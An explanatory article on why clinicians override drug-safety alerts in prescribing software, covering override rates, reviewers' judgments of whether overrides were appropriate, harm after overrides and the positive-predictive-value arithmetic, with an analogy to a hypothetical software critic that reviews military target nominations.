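# Why clinicians override drug-safety alerts, and whether a critic of military target nominations would be ignored too

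## How a prescribing alert works

A prescribing alert is a warning that a clinician sees on screen after entering a prescription and before the order takes effect. Clinicians enter prescriptions and other orders in software that most of the research calls CPOE, for computerized provider order entry. The software compares each new drug with the patient's current drugs, recorded allergies and sometimes test results, and shows an alert when a rule detects a conflict. The clinician can then cancel the order, change it or go ahead anyway. Going ahead is called an override, and clinicians override most alerts.

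That habit matters outside hospitals too. Armed forces draw up target nominations, which are proposals to attack a particular person, object or place, and submit them for approval. Software could examine a nomination and object when it finds a possible error or unlawful harm. Such a targeting critic would be in the same position as a prescribing alert, because in both cases a machine objects to something a person has already proposed. Hospitals have dealt with such objections for decades, so their experience is a sensible guide to how a targeting critic might fare.

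### Why hospitals adopted the software

Bates, a researcher at Harvard Medical School, cites two inpatient studies, one of adults and one of children, in which about half of medication errors were made when the drug was ordered. Apart from missed doses, the main types of error were the wrong dose, frequency or route into the body. Typing an order avoids bad handwriting and lets software check the order before anyone acts on it.

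*Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US government research agency, reviewed 33 articles, most of them systematic reviews. It found moderate-strength evidence that order entry with medication alerts is associated with fewer medication errors, but only low-strength evidence that it prevents adverse drug events, which are injuries caused by a drug. Many errors harm nobody, so a fall in errors need not bring an equal fall in injuries. The review could not estimate the net benefit with any confidence, because studies seldom measured both the benefits and the harms of alerts in the same place.

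The older results may also not apply to current tools. In one early randomized trial, errors that nobody caught in time fell by 55%. But researchers in the 1990s and 2000s often built and tuned such systems for their own hospitals. AHRQ points out that outside companies now develop most alerting tools, which fit local conditions less closely.

A 2009 US law, the HITECH Act, drove the change by paying hospitals and doctors to adopt certified electronic records and put them to "meaningful use". The programme's second stage required them to keep drug-drug and drug-allergy interaction checks switched on for the whole reporting period. Between 2013 and 2014, as that stage took effect, the share of non-federal acute care hospitals with certified records rose from 59% to 97%.

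The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) explains the certification rule for these checks in *Drug-drug, drug-allergy interaction checks for CPOE* (2024). Before a medication order is complete, the software must automatically warn the user of drug combinations and allergies that rule the drug out. Developers decide how the warning looks, and since 2017 they have met the testing requirement by attesting that their product complies. A recent round of deregulation seems to have left the checks in place. Vaidya (2026) reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the final rule of October 2026 cut 14 certification criteria and revised seven, but the interaction checks do not appear among the clinical criteria in the table of contents of ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026).

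Employers also press hospitals to use these alerts. The Leapfrog Group, an employer-based organisation that rates hospitals, sets two conditions in its *Factsheet* (2026). Prescribers must enter at least 85% of inpatient medication orders through a system with error-prevention software, and the system must alert them to at least 60% of common, serious prescribing errors in a test with invented patients.

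### One order, step by step

Suppose a hospital patient takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and develops an infection. A junior doctor decides to prescribe trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic sold as Bactrim or Septra. The combination is dangerous because the antibiotic can raise the level of warfarin in the patient's blood, and too much warfarin causes bleeding.

The doctor selects the antibiotic, dose and frequency on the screen. Each choice becomes a coded entry, which matters because ONC expects the checks to run only on structured data. If a colleague mentioned the warfarin in a typed note but never entered it on the medication list, the software cannot check the antibiotic against it.

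Next, the software pairs the new drug with each drug on the list. *OntoPharma* describes one such system, which compares standard drug codes and counts an interaction only if the two prescriptions overlap in time. It leaves out drugs that the patient takes only "as needed".

The software then looks for the pair in a database of known interactions, which the hospital has usually bought from a specialist company. Developers typically turn this knowledge into a set of alerting rules, as the paper *A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals* explains. Here, the rule is to show a warning if the patient has active orders for both warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Certified software must let designated users or an administrator adjust the severity level of interaction warnings, so two hospitals with the same database can show their doctors different warnings.

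When an order triggers the rule, a box appears that names the two drugs and the danger, and it may suggest an alternative. The box can appear whichever drug is ordered first. At two Philadelphia hospitals that tested an alert for this pair, it appeared whether the clinician added the antibiotic to warfarin, added warfarin to the antibiotic or ordered both together, according to HealthExec's *CPOE hard-stop alerts have limitations*.

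Leapfrog Group's *Guidance for the 2025 Leapfrog CPOE Evaluation Tool* (2025) advises considering a different antibiotic. If the patient needs this one, the doctor should check the INR (a blood test of how slowly the patient's blood clots) early and often, and may lower the warfarin dose in advance. A careful doctor could therefore override the alert and still be following the guidance.

Many systems ask for a reason at this point. The US Department of Veterans Affairs' order-checking software lets each site choose whether the prescriber must give one, according to WorldVistA's help page *Order Checking*. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides of interaction alerts in primary care. Prescribers had picked "will monitor as recommended" in 43.9% of cases, "will adjust dose as recommended" in 16.9%, "patient has already tolerated combination" in 15.7% and "other" in 19.7%.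 Few of those who chose "other" typed an explanation. Picking "will monitor" records an intention but does not in itself order a blood test.

### The types of alert and the data behind them

Interaction alerts are one of several types of prescribing alert. Each type depends on particular entries in the patient's record and goes wrong in its own way when those entries are missing or out of date.

| Alert type | Example | Patient data the rule reads | What the rule often lacks |
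|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | Current medication list | Clotting results; whether the patient has already tolerated the pair |
| Allergy | Amoxicillin for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy | Allergy list | Whether the entry is accurate; later use without a reaction |
| Duplicate | Two drugs of one class, such as captopril and lisinopril | Current medication list | Whether the doctor is switching from one to the other |
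| Dose | Ten times the normal dose of digoxin, a heart drug | The order itself; sometimes other orders for the same ingredient | Body weight and kidney function, in simple versions |
| Kidney function | Nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic, in severe kidney failure | Latest creatinine or filtration result | A recent result, or any link to the laboratory |
| Age | Diazepam for a patient over 65 | Date of birth | How frail or robust the patient is |
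| Pregnancy | Isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects | Coded diagnosis or pregnancy status | A pregnancy that nobody has coded |

The Leapfrog Group's test divides these alerts into two types. Medication-specific alerts, which include interaction and dose alerts, apply whenever a clinician orders the drug or the pair of drugs, whoever the patient is. Scenario-specific alerts depend on the patient's age, diagnoses (including pregnancy) or laboratory values, such as those for kidney function.

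A plain interaction rule therefore gives the same warning for a patient whose clotting the ward tests every morning as for a patient about to go home with no follow-up. The warning adds little for the first patient's doctor but may be vital for the second's. The software could distinguish the two cases only if it received extra data. In the hospital study *Identification of Medication Prescription Errors and Factors of Clinical Relevance*, the prescribing software on some wards had no connection to laboratory results, so nobody had enabled its check for kidney dosing. Clinical pharmacology staff checked those doses by hand.

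The reasons clinicians give for overriding alerts also point to gaps in the data. In the studies covered by the systematic review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, prescribers commonly responded to allergy alerts by saying that the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction, and some said that the allergy entry in the record was wrong. These prescribers had, or believed they had, information that the rule did not use.

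Another gap is that certification covers only the checks made when a doctor orders a drug. If a nurse records an allergy an hour after the order, certified software does not have to run the check again.

### Passive alerts, soft stops and hard stops

Alerts based on the same rule can differ in how much they interrupt the user. A passive alert is a message on the screen that the user need not answer, such as a line of coloured text beside the order. A soft stop halts the work until the user dismisses the alert or gives a reason. A hard stop blocks the order outright.

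Strom, Schinnar and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania compared the milder forms of alert in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (2010). One was a commercial passive alert, and the other required the prescriber to respond. The test case was warfarin combined with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen.

Hard stops suit very few orders. The Leapfrog Group recommends them only where a drug or combination is never acceptable. It gives the example of injecting the cancer drug vincristine into the spinal fluid, which has killed patients. The group advises an alert but not a hard stop for warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because some patients need both.

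A near-hard stop falls between a soft stop and a hard stop. It blocks the order unless another person lifts the block. The alert in the Philadelphia trial was close to this type. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) reproduces its wording, which described the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. A doctor with an urgent case had to telephone the pharmacy. The designers allowed one exception, for doctors who entered that they were giving the antibiotic to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia.

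### A critic and not a recommender

In the warfarin example, the software gave its warning only after the doctor had chosen an antibiotic. The warning is a critiquing alert, which flags a problem with a decision that a person has already proposed. A recommender instead proposes a decision before the person has made one. A critiquing alert may also suggest a safer drug, but only in response to an order.

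Medical computing researchers drew this distinction decades ago. Many early medical programs followed what *Critiquing Based on Computer-Stored Medical Records* (van der Lei, 1991) calls the consultation model, in which the program takes in facts about the patient, asks questions and gives advice. MYCIN, a Stanford program, used this model to diagnose infections and recommend antibiotics.

Perry Miller, of Yale's anesthesiology department, thought doctors might more readily accept a program that commented on their own plans. *ATTENDING* (Miller, 1983) presents a system that critiques a doctor's plan for an anesthetic. Miller argued that it could avoid social, medical and medicolegal drawbacks of programs that in effect tell a physician what to do. His group used it experimentally to teach anesthesia residents, according to his conference paper *Medical Plan-Analysis* (Miller, 1983).

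*Artificial intelligence research in anesthesia and intensive care* (Rennels and Miller, 1988) describes how ATTENDING worked. The doctor entered details of the patient and the operation, then a plan for each stage of the anesthetic. The program stored the possible techniques as a network of choices, each with a list of risks. The doctor's plan formed one path through the network. The program compared the plan's risks with those of other paths and wrote a discussion in ordinary English.

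In Rennels and Miller's example, the patient has severe asthma and possibly a low blood volume, and the doctor plans to start the anesthetic with thiopental. The critique lists two risks, tightened airways and a fall in blood pressure. It then suggests ketamine as an alternative because it opens the airways and supports blood pressure. The doctor still makes the choice. Rennels and Miller expected the approach to be most useful in areas of medicine that leave room for judgment and different styles of practice.

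A modern prescribing alert does far less. It usually checks one order against one rule, with no information about the doctor's plan. ATTENDING asked the doctor for the plan. Van der Lei's HyperCritic, a program that commented on family doctors' treatment of high blood pressure, had to infer it from their stored records alone. Van der Lei argued that a critique depends on recognising what the doctor is trying to achieve, but he left open whether the records contained enough to show that. The designers of a targeting critic would also have to decide whether to ask for the reasoning behind a nomination, infer it or do without it.

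### How to measure a critic's accuracy

Any critic that either objects or stays silent can produce four outcomes.

| | Alert appears | No alert appears |
|---|---|---|
| **The order is faulty** | True alert | Missed error |
| **The order is sound** | False alarm | Correct silence |

Four measures follow from the table. Sensitivity is the share of faulty orders that trigger an alert, so missed errors lower it. Specificity is the share of sound orders that trigger no alert, so false alarms lower it. The base rate is the share of all orders that are faulty. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that point to a real problem. Doctors experience this last measure in daily work because they see the alerts but not the cases where the software was right not to alert them.

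Positive predictive value depends on the other three measures. If a rule's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, a larger share of its alerts will be false alarms on a ward where doctors make fewer mistakes. The Leapfrog Group's 60% threshold is a test of sensitivity, because it counts how many faulty test orders set off a warning. The test also includes some trivial drug pairs that should not set one off, but it cannot show what share of the alerts on a working ward deserve attention.

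All four measures also depend on someone's judgment of what counts as faulty. The doctor of the patient on warfarin, for example, had already arranged daily clotting tests. The two drugs do interact, so a reviewer who checks only for an interaction will record a true alert, but one who asks whether the order needed to change will record a false alarm.

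## How often alerts are overridden, and how often rightly

Researchers have found high override rates for prescribing alerts almost everywhere they have looked. They have also found that many overrides are reasonable, and they have rarely checked what happened to the patients afterwards. A high override rate alone therefore does not show that the alerts have failed. The common argument that it does also assumes that clinicians who override alerts have disregarded them, that they were wrong to do so, and that patients were harmed.

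### Published override rates

Doctors at Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam told Heleen van der Sijs, a project leader for the order entry system there, that they often dismissed its alerts without reading them. In *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006), she and three colleagues reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts.

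Only nine of the papers gave any rates, and a few of the figures lie outside that range. Van der Sijs (2009) lists them in her doctoral thesis, *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. At one teaching hospital, clinicians overrode 27% of warnings about serious overdoses but 93% of warnings about minor interactions. In a primary care study in Montreal, they overrode only 35% of interaction alerts, probably because the researchers had put some interaction warnings into a separate "toxicity" category, where clinicians overrode 84% of alerts.

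*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug-interaction alerts, 25 of which reported how clinicians responded. The pooled estimate of the average override rate was 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%, so the average is a poor guide to any one hospital.

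*An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports a rate near the top of that range. Doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 6,551 of 7,098 interaction alerts for inpatients during 2020, or about 92%.

Override rates can also change over time in the same place. At a Boston teaching hospital covered by van der Sijs's review, overrides of alerts for definite allergies rose from 49% to 73% over five years. Fatigue could explain the rise, but so could changes in the alerts or the patients.

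Nobody has established an acceptable override rate. Van der Sijs found a proposal by Bates and colleagues that hospitals should keep it below 40%, but they gave no reason for that number. The argument's first premise, that clinicians override most alerts, holds in most studies, although the share depends heavily on how researchers count.

### What counts as an override

Some researchers count an override whenever a clinician clicks past an alert. Others look at what happened to the order. In van der Sijs's review, an alert counts as overridden if the clinician then neither cancelled nor changed the order. These definitions can produce very different override rates from the same behaviour.

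Suppose the alert for warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole appears ten times on a ward, and the doctors respond as follows. The numbers are invented.

| What the doctor did | Times | Clicked "override"? | Left both drugs and doses unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the antibiotic in the alert box | 2 | No | No |
| Overrode the alert, then chose a different antibiotic | 2 | Yes | No |
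| Overrode the alert, then lowered the warfarin dose | 1 | Yes | No |
| Overrode the alert, then ordered an extra clotting test | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Overrode the alert and did nothing more | 3 | Yes | Yes |

A researcher who counts clicks will find eight overrides in ten alerts, a rate of 80%, while counting unchanged prescriptions gives five, or 50%. Both rates overstate how many doctors disregarded the warning, because two of the five who left the prescription unchanged ordered the clotting test that the guidance recommends. Only three doctors in ten did nothing about the danger.

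The override rate also depends on which alerts a study counts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, by Slight and colleagues, covered 24,849 interaction alerts of intermediate severity at 36 primary care practices linked to two Boston hospitals. Prescribers overrode 14,966 of them, or 60.2%. For the most severe interactions, the software made the prescriber stop one of the drugs, so no override was possible. For the mildest, it showed only a passive alert. Including the most severe interactions would have lowered the rate, while including the mildest could have raised it if the researchers had counted every unanswered message as an override.

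*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compares 22 systematic reviews of alerts. It counts several behaviours as overrides, including no response, a limited response and outright dismissal. Ten of the reviews gave an override rate and ten gave an acceptance rate. Subtracting one rate from 100% gives the other only if the researchers classed every alert as either overridden or accepted.

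Clinicians follow up fewer overrides than their stated reasons suggest. Slight and colleagues checked the records of 121 patients whose prescribers had given "will monitor as recommended" as the reason for an override that the reviewers considered appropriate. They allowed a fixed time for each test, such as three days for methotrexate and three weeks for the clotting test used with warfarin. Prescribers had ordered the right test in time in only 43 cases, or about 36%.

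Those who promised to adjust a dose followed through more often, with 21 of 35 doing so. When prescribers said the patient had already tolerated the combination, the records supported them in 63 of 78 cases. The researchers thought some prescribers might have picked any available reason to get past the alert.

Counting override clicks therefore overstates how often clinicians disregard a warning, and counting their promises to monitor overstates how often they act on it. The same problem would arise with a targeting critic. An officer might dismiss its objection about civilians near a building, then ask for new surveillance before approving the attack. If the log recorded only the dismissal, the critic would appear to have had no influence.

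### How reviewers decide whether an override was right

The argument's next assumption is that overriding an alert is usually a mistake. Researchers test this by having pharmacists or doctors judge a sample of overrides. The researchers normally write criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines and clinical experience, and the reviewers apply them to patients' records. If two reviewers disagree, they discuss the case or ask a third person to decide.

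*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review by Poly and colleagues, covers 23 studies published up to 2019. The studies that measured agreement between reviewers reported kappa scores of 0.79 to 0.97. Kappa measures agreement after allowing for chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The reviewers applied the same criteria consistently, but they could have agreed this closely whether the criteria were strict or lenient.

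How many overrides count as appropriate depends heavily on the criteria, as the study by Slight and colleagues shows. They randomly picked eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, 496 in all. A doctor and a pharmacist then screened these mainly by drug pair. They classed an override as inappropriate if the pair increased the risk of certain harms, such as a dangerous heart rhythm, a sharp fall in blood pressure or a seizure. They made exceptions for products such as skin creams and eye drops, which put little of the drug into the blood.

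By this method, 338 of the 496 overrides (68.2%) were appropriate. Of the other 158, the largest group involved drug combinations that can make blood pressure fall sharply. An academic pharmacist then read the patients' records, but only for the 338 overrides judged appropriate. An override could therefore have been judged inappropriate without anyone looking closely at whether the doctor had a good reason to give that patient a risky combination.

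The 68.2% share of overrides judged appropriate could also be too high. The pharmacist found that prescribers had done what they said, or that their stated reason was true, in 214 of the 338 cases. If an override counts as appropriate only when both the drug pair and the follow-up are acceptable, the share falls to 43% of the original 496. Neither percentage can be generalized to all 14,966 overrides, because the researchers deliberately chose the prescribers who overrode most.

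### How often overrides are appropriate

The National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, a much larger study, covered 157,483 alerts on about two million medication orders. On average, 53% of overrides were appropriate, but the share ranged from 12% for kidney alerts to 92% for allergy alerts. A doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse judged the overrides, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.89.

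Poly and colleagues also list how often clinicians in this study overrode each type of alert. Multiplying that rate by the share of overrides that were inappropriate gives an estimate of the share of all alerts that clinicians wrongly overrode. The estimate is rough because the reviewers examined only a sample of the overrides.

| Alert type | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate | Estimated share of all alerts wrongly overridden |
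|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69% |
| Allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6% |
| Interaction | 60.2% | 12% | 53% |
| Age | 79.0% | 39% | 48% |
| Suggestion to use a drug on the preferred list | 85.0% | 57% | 37% |
| Duplicate | 28.6% | 82% | 5% |

Clinicians overrode kidney alerts and allergy alerts at almost the same rate, but they were usually wrong to override the kidney alerts and usually right to override the allergy alerts. By this estimate, they were about 11 times as likely to wrongly override a kidney alert as an allergy alert, a difference that override rates alone don't show.

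The high score for allergy overrides fits the reason clinicians often give, that the patient has already taken the drug without a reaction. A kidney alert usually depends on a recent blood test, and a busy doctor may have no more information about the result than the software has. This difference in information plausibly explains the gap, although these figures alone cannot confirm it.

A later study examined three years of inpatient alerts at a teaching hospital, where clinicians overrode nearly 340,000 alerts, according to *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019) on PSNet, AHRQ's patient safety website. Poly and colleagues' figures again differ widely by alert type. Reviewers approved 96.5% of overrides of allergy alerts and 98% of overrides of duplicate-drug alerts, but only 62% of overrides of interaction alerts. The figure for duplicates may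 be high because doctors were switching patients from one drug to another.

The results for interaction alerts are the hardest to interpret. The outpatient study found only 12% of interaction overrides appropriate, whereas Slight and colleagues found 68.2%. Both studies covered 2009 to 2011, and several researchers worked on both. Slight and colleagues chose the clinicians who overrode alerts most often, who might be expected to make worse decisions than other clinicians. Different criteria are a more likely reason for the gap than different behaviour, although a copying error in the review is also possible.

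Across the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues examined, the share of drug-interaction alert overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to more than 90%. That range is too wide for any single percentage to describe how well clinicians handle these alerts. Some of the extreme figures also come from very small samples. Poly and colleagues list one study in which none of the interaction overrides was appropriate, but the reviewers judged only 15, all of which had "inaccurate warning" as the clinician's chosen reason.

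Some numbers in Poly and colleagues' review also need to be read with care. One table gives Slight and colleagues' override rate as 53.4%, while another gives 60%. Slight and colleagues' paper gives 60.2%. In that paper, 53.4% is the share of the reviewed overrides that involved the ten most common pairs of drug classes.

A second discrepancy may come from confusing whether an alert was valid with whether overriding it was appropriate. Weingart and colleagues studied drug alerts in primary care in Boston. Poly and colleagues report that 63.5% of the overrides in that study were appropriate. Van der Sijs reports that reviewers agreed with the clinicians in 95.6% of overrides of valid alerts. She also reports that 36.5% and 39% of alerts were false positives in two studies, one of them Weingart's. The 63.5% may therefore be the share of alerts that were valid, since 63.5% and 36.5% add up to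 100%.

If so, the software in the Boston study was right about the interaction or allergy in most cases, and reviewers still thought the clinicians were right to go ahead in nearly all of them. As in the warfarin example, a correct warning does not always mean that the order should change.

Much of this evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Bates co-wrote 16 of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review, and many of these used records from the same group of Boston hospitals. The studies' methods are careful and unusually well documented, but hospitals elsewhere use different rules, and their clinicians may have different habits.

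Whether an override is likely to be a mistake therefore depends on the type of alert. In these studies, clinicians were usually right to override allergy and duplicate alerts. In the outpatient study, however, most overrides of kidney alerts were mistakes, and clinicians apparently dismissed many useful warnings.

### Harm after an override

A wrong override injures a patient only if no pharmacist or nurse catches the problem, the patient takes the drug, and the patient reacts badly to it. Most of the interactions the software checks for do not lead to injury, even when no alert appears.

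*Drug-drug interactions and actual harm to hospitalized patients* (2024) measured how often interactions harmed patients at three Australian hospitals that had no interaction alerts. Of 1,186 admissions, 70.1% involved at least one potential interaction, and 42.6% involved one that was clinically relevant to the patient. An expert panel found actual harm in 11 admissions (0.9%). *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms* covered five Australian hospitals, two of which introduced alerts. It identified 37,229 potential interactions, of which 200 (about 0.5%) resulted in harm.

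Figures for overrides are somewhat higher but still low. Van der Sijs's review found three studies that had looked for adverse drug events afterwards, and these followed 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of overrides. Not all of them were avoidable, since a drug can injure a patient even when prescribing it was the right decision. Two of the studies reported the rate of preventable events, which was 0.8% of overrides in one and zero in the other.

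The best evidence on whether inappropriate overrides are more dangerous comes from intensive care, where patients take many drugs and staff watch them closely. In *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides*, Wong, Rehr and colleagues (2018) followed adults in intensive care whose clinicians had overridden high-dose warnings. Poly and colleagues report that adverse drug events followed 1.3 of every 100 appropriate overrides and 5.0 of every 100 inappropriate ones.

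Poly and colleagues also summarise an intensive care study of five types of alert from 2016 and 2017. There were 2.74 adverse drug events per 100 appropriate overrides and 16.5 per 100 inappropriate ones. The rate was higher for inappropriate overrides with every type of alert.

| Alert type | Adverse drug events per 100 appropriate overrides | Adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides |
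|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 0.6 | 11.5 |
| Interaction | 2.0 | 11.4 |
| Dose | 11.1 | 17.6 |
| Age | 0 | 11.1 |
| Kidney function | 0 | 30.8 |

After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and how ill the patients were, the odds of an adverse drug event were about six times as high after an inappropriate override as after an appropriate one. Patients with inappropriate overrides also spent an average of 2.25 more days in intensive care. These results suggest that the reviewers' judgments were meaningful, because the two groups should have fared about equally well if the label "inappropriate" had been arbitrary.

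The size of the effect is less certain. The researchers classed 52 of the 56 adverse drug events as only possibly due to the drug, because something else, such as the patient's illness, could have caused them. They also counted a heart tracing beyond a set limit as an injury, even if the patient felt nothing. They could not assign overrides at random, so wrong overrides may have been more common among patients already at greater risk, in ways the adjustment did not capture.

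An earlier study from intensive care found a similar pattern. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) describes more than 47,000 overridden alerts, most of them overridden appropriately and without harm. The researchers identified only seven adverse drug events in their sample, and such events were more likely after a mistaken override.

There is little evidence from outside intensive care that inappropriate overrides lead to more injuries than appropriate ones. Poly and colleagues list five studies that compared the two, and state that all five found more injuries after inappropriate overrides. Three took place in intensive care. One of the other two is an allergy study. According to van der Sijs, none of the adverse drug events in it was preventable, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that wrong decisions caused the extra injuries.

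For most hospitals, nobody knows how many patients were injured because clinicians overrode alerts. Only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review assessed clinical outcomes. The large inpatient study judged whether overrides were appropriate, but Poly and colleagues list no data from it on adverse drug events.

### What an override rate can and cannot show

A hospital can use its override rates to decide which alerts to examine, as long as its alert rules and its way of counting overrides stay the same from month to month. If doctors dismiss almost every alert of one type, the rule may be poor or the doctors may be missing a real danger. Someone has to read a sample of records to find out which.

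Clinicians in the 2016 and 2017 intensive care study overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts, and reviewers considered 87.5% of the overrides they examined appropriate. In the outpatient study, clinicians overrode a smaller share of kidney alerts, 78%, but reviewers considered only 12% of those overrides appropriate. The override rate was higher in intensive care mainly because the alerts were worse. They often appeared when a doctor ordered potassium or magnesium for a patient who needed it.

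Overrides need checking even when they are rare. The same intensive care clinicians overrode only 2.3% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients. These alerts seem to have worked well, but reviewers approved only 14.3% of the overrides, although they had few to judge. A hospital can have any combination of override rate and share of appropriate overrides, because the two measure different things.

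Alerts can still have a lot of influence when clinicians override well over half of them. In Slight and colleagues' study, prescribers accepted about 40% of the alerts, or nearly 9,900 warnings over three years. If even a small fraction of those stopped a serious mistake, the alerts may have been worth having. The study does not show whether they did, because the reviewers judged only a sample of the overrides and none of the accepted alerts.

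Accepted alerts matter too, because a clinician can be wrong to follow one. Van der Sijs includes this outcome in her diagram of how alerts lead to errors. If a mistaken warning leads a doctor to cancel a drug the patient needs, the cancellation is itself a medication error. A hospital that tried to lower its override rate might therefore do harm by persuading doctors to accept bad advice. Reviewers of a targeting critic would also need to examine both the nominations that officers withdrew after an objection and those they kept.

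Of the 22 research reviews that Ray and colleagues examined, only three reported whether overrides were appropriate. Override rates are easy to collect because the software logs every click, but judging whether an override was appropriate takes hours of skilled work with patients' records. This is probably why the override rate has become the usual measure of success.

To find out whether alerts help patients, researchers have to compare similar patients treated with and without them. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found eight such comparisons from 1990 to the end of 2024, seven of them randomized trials, with 43,413 patients in all. Alerts about doubled the odds of a change in prescribing, so clinicians were evidently not ignoring them altogether, though the confidence interval ran from almost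 no effect to a fourfold increase.

The benefit to patients was much less clear. The odds of the adverse interactions that the alerts targeted were 14% lower with alerts, but the confidence interval ran from a 44% reduction to a 34% increase. Death rates were similar in the two groups. These results are compatible with a worthwhile benefit but do not demonstrate one.

This kind of research is difficult because harm is rare. In the Australian hospitals without alerts, interactions injured patients in 0.9% of admissions. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 5,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to half that rate. Of the seven trials that Holbrook and colleagues found, five assigned whole groups, rather than individuals, to receive alerts or not. Such trials need even more patients, because people treated by the same clinicians or in the same place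 tend to have similar results.

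## False alarms and the arithmetic of rare errors

Harm from drug interactions is rare, which makes alerts hard to test. Faulty orders are also rare, so even an accurate rule will mostly interrupt doctors who have made no mistake. A doctor who overrides nine alerts in ten may therefore be using good judgment.

### From accuracy to predictive value

Suppose doctors at a hospital enter 10,000 orders, of which 1% are faulty. The ordering software flags 90% of the faulty orders and 10% of the correct ones. The numbers are invented.

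Of the 10,000 orders, 100 are faulty and 9,900 are sound. The software flags 90% of the faulty orders, so it catches 90 errors and misses 10. It also flags 10% of the sound orders, which produces 990 false alarms. Doctors therefore see 1,080 alerts, of which 90, or one in twelve, point to a real problem. This proportion, 8.3%, is the positive predictive value.

The same steps give a general formula:

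Positive predictive value = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]

With the numbers above, this is 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.099), which is again 8.3%. The result is low because sound orders outnumber faulty ones 99 to 1, so a small error rate among the sound orders produces many false alarms. The alert is still informative, since the chance that an order is faulty is 1% before it appears and about eight times as high afterwards.

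If sensitivity and specificity stay at 90%, the predictive value depends entirely on how often doctors make mistakes.

| Faulty orders per 10,000 | True alerts | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |
| 50 | 45 | 995 | 4.3% |
| 100 | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| 500 | 450 | 950 | 32.1% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 900 | 50.0% |

Better prescribing therefore makes the alerts look worse, even if nobody has changed the software.

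Even if the software caught every error, the predictive value in the original example would rise only to 9.2%. For at least half of the alerts to be right, the software could produce no more than 90 false alarms among the 9,900 sound orders, to match its 90 true alerts. Its specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 99.1%, which means removing ten of every eleven false alarms. A stricter rule would probably also miss some of the errors that the old rule caught.

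Warning systems of all kinds have this problem. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) points out that automated detectors often have a low predictive value even when they are very sensitive and use very strict thresholds. A targeting critic would have the same problem if most nominations were sound.

When few alerts are true, even a doctor with perfect judgment will override most of them. In the example, a doctor who overrode every false alarm and heeded every true alert would have an override rate of 91.7%, well above the average of 79.8% that O'Sullivan and colleagues calculated for real interaction alerts. The comparison does not show whether real doctors override the right alerts.

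### One alert in eleven

Hospitals rarely know their base rate of faulty orders, so researchers usually estimate predictive value by reviewing a sample of alerts. Tukukino, Parodi López and colleagues (2022), in *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, did this at two Swedish primary care centres with 274 patients aged 65 or over who took at least two drugs. The software showed 405 interaction alerts for 151 of these patients.

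Two specialist doctors read the patients' records and decided whether each alert justified further action before the next regular visit. They worked separately, then settled disagreements by discussion. They judged that 35 of the 405 alerts, or about 9%, warranted action. The most common actions were switching to a similar drug that interacted less, telling the patient to take the two drugs at different times, and ordering a laboratory test.

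The share varied greatly with the database's own grading of the interactions.

| Grade in the Swedish database | Alerts | Alerts that warranted further action |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical relevance uncertain or variable | 199 | 0 |
| Relevant, but manageable by changing the dose or timing | 197 | 31 (16%) |
| Relevant, and doctors should avoid the combination | 9 | 4 (44%) |

Almost half of the alerts were in the lowest grade, and none of those justified any action. The highest grade had nine alerts, too few for a reliable percentage.

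The overall figure happens to be close to the 8.3% in the invented example, but the two figures measure slightly different things. Most of the other 370 Swedish alerts concerned real interactions that doctors were already managing or that did not matter for the particular patient. For example, only one of the 26 warfarin alerts in the two higher grades required action. The treatment in the other cases could usually be left alone because the patient was having regular clotting tests. In 25 of 32 alerts about drugs that patients should take at different times, someone had already told the patient to do so.

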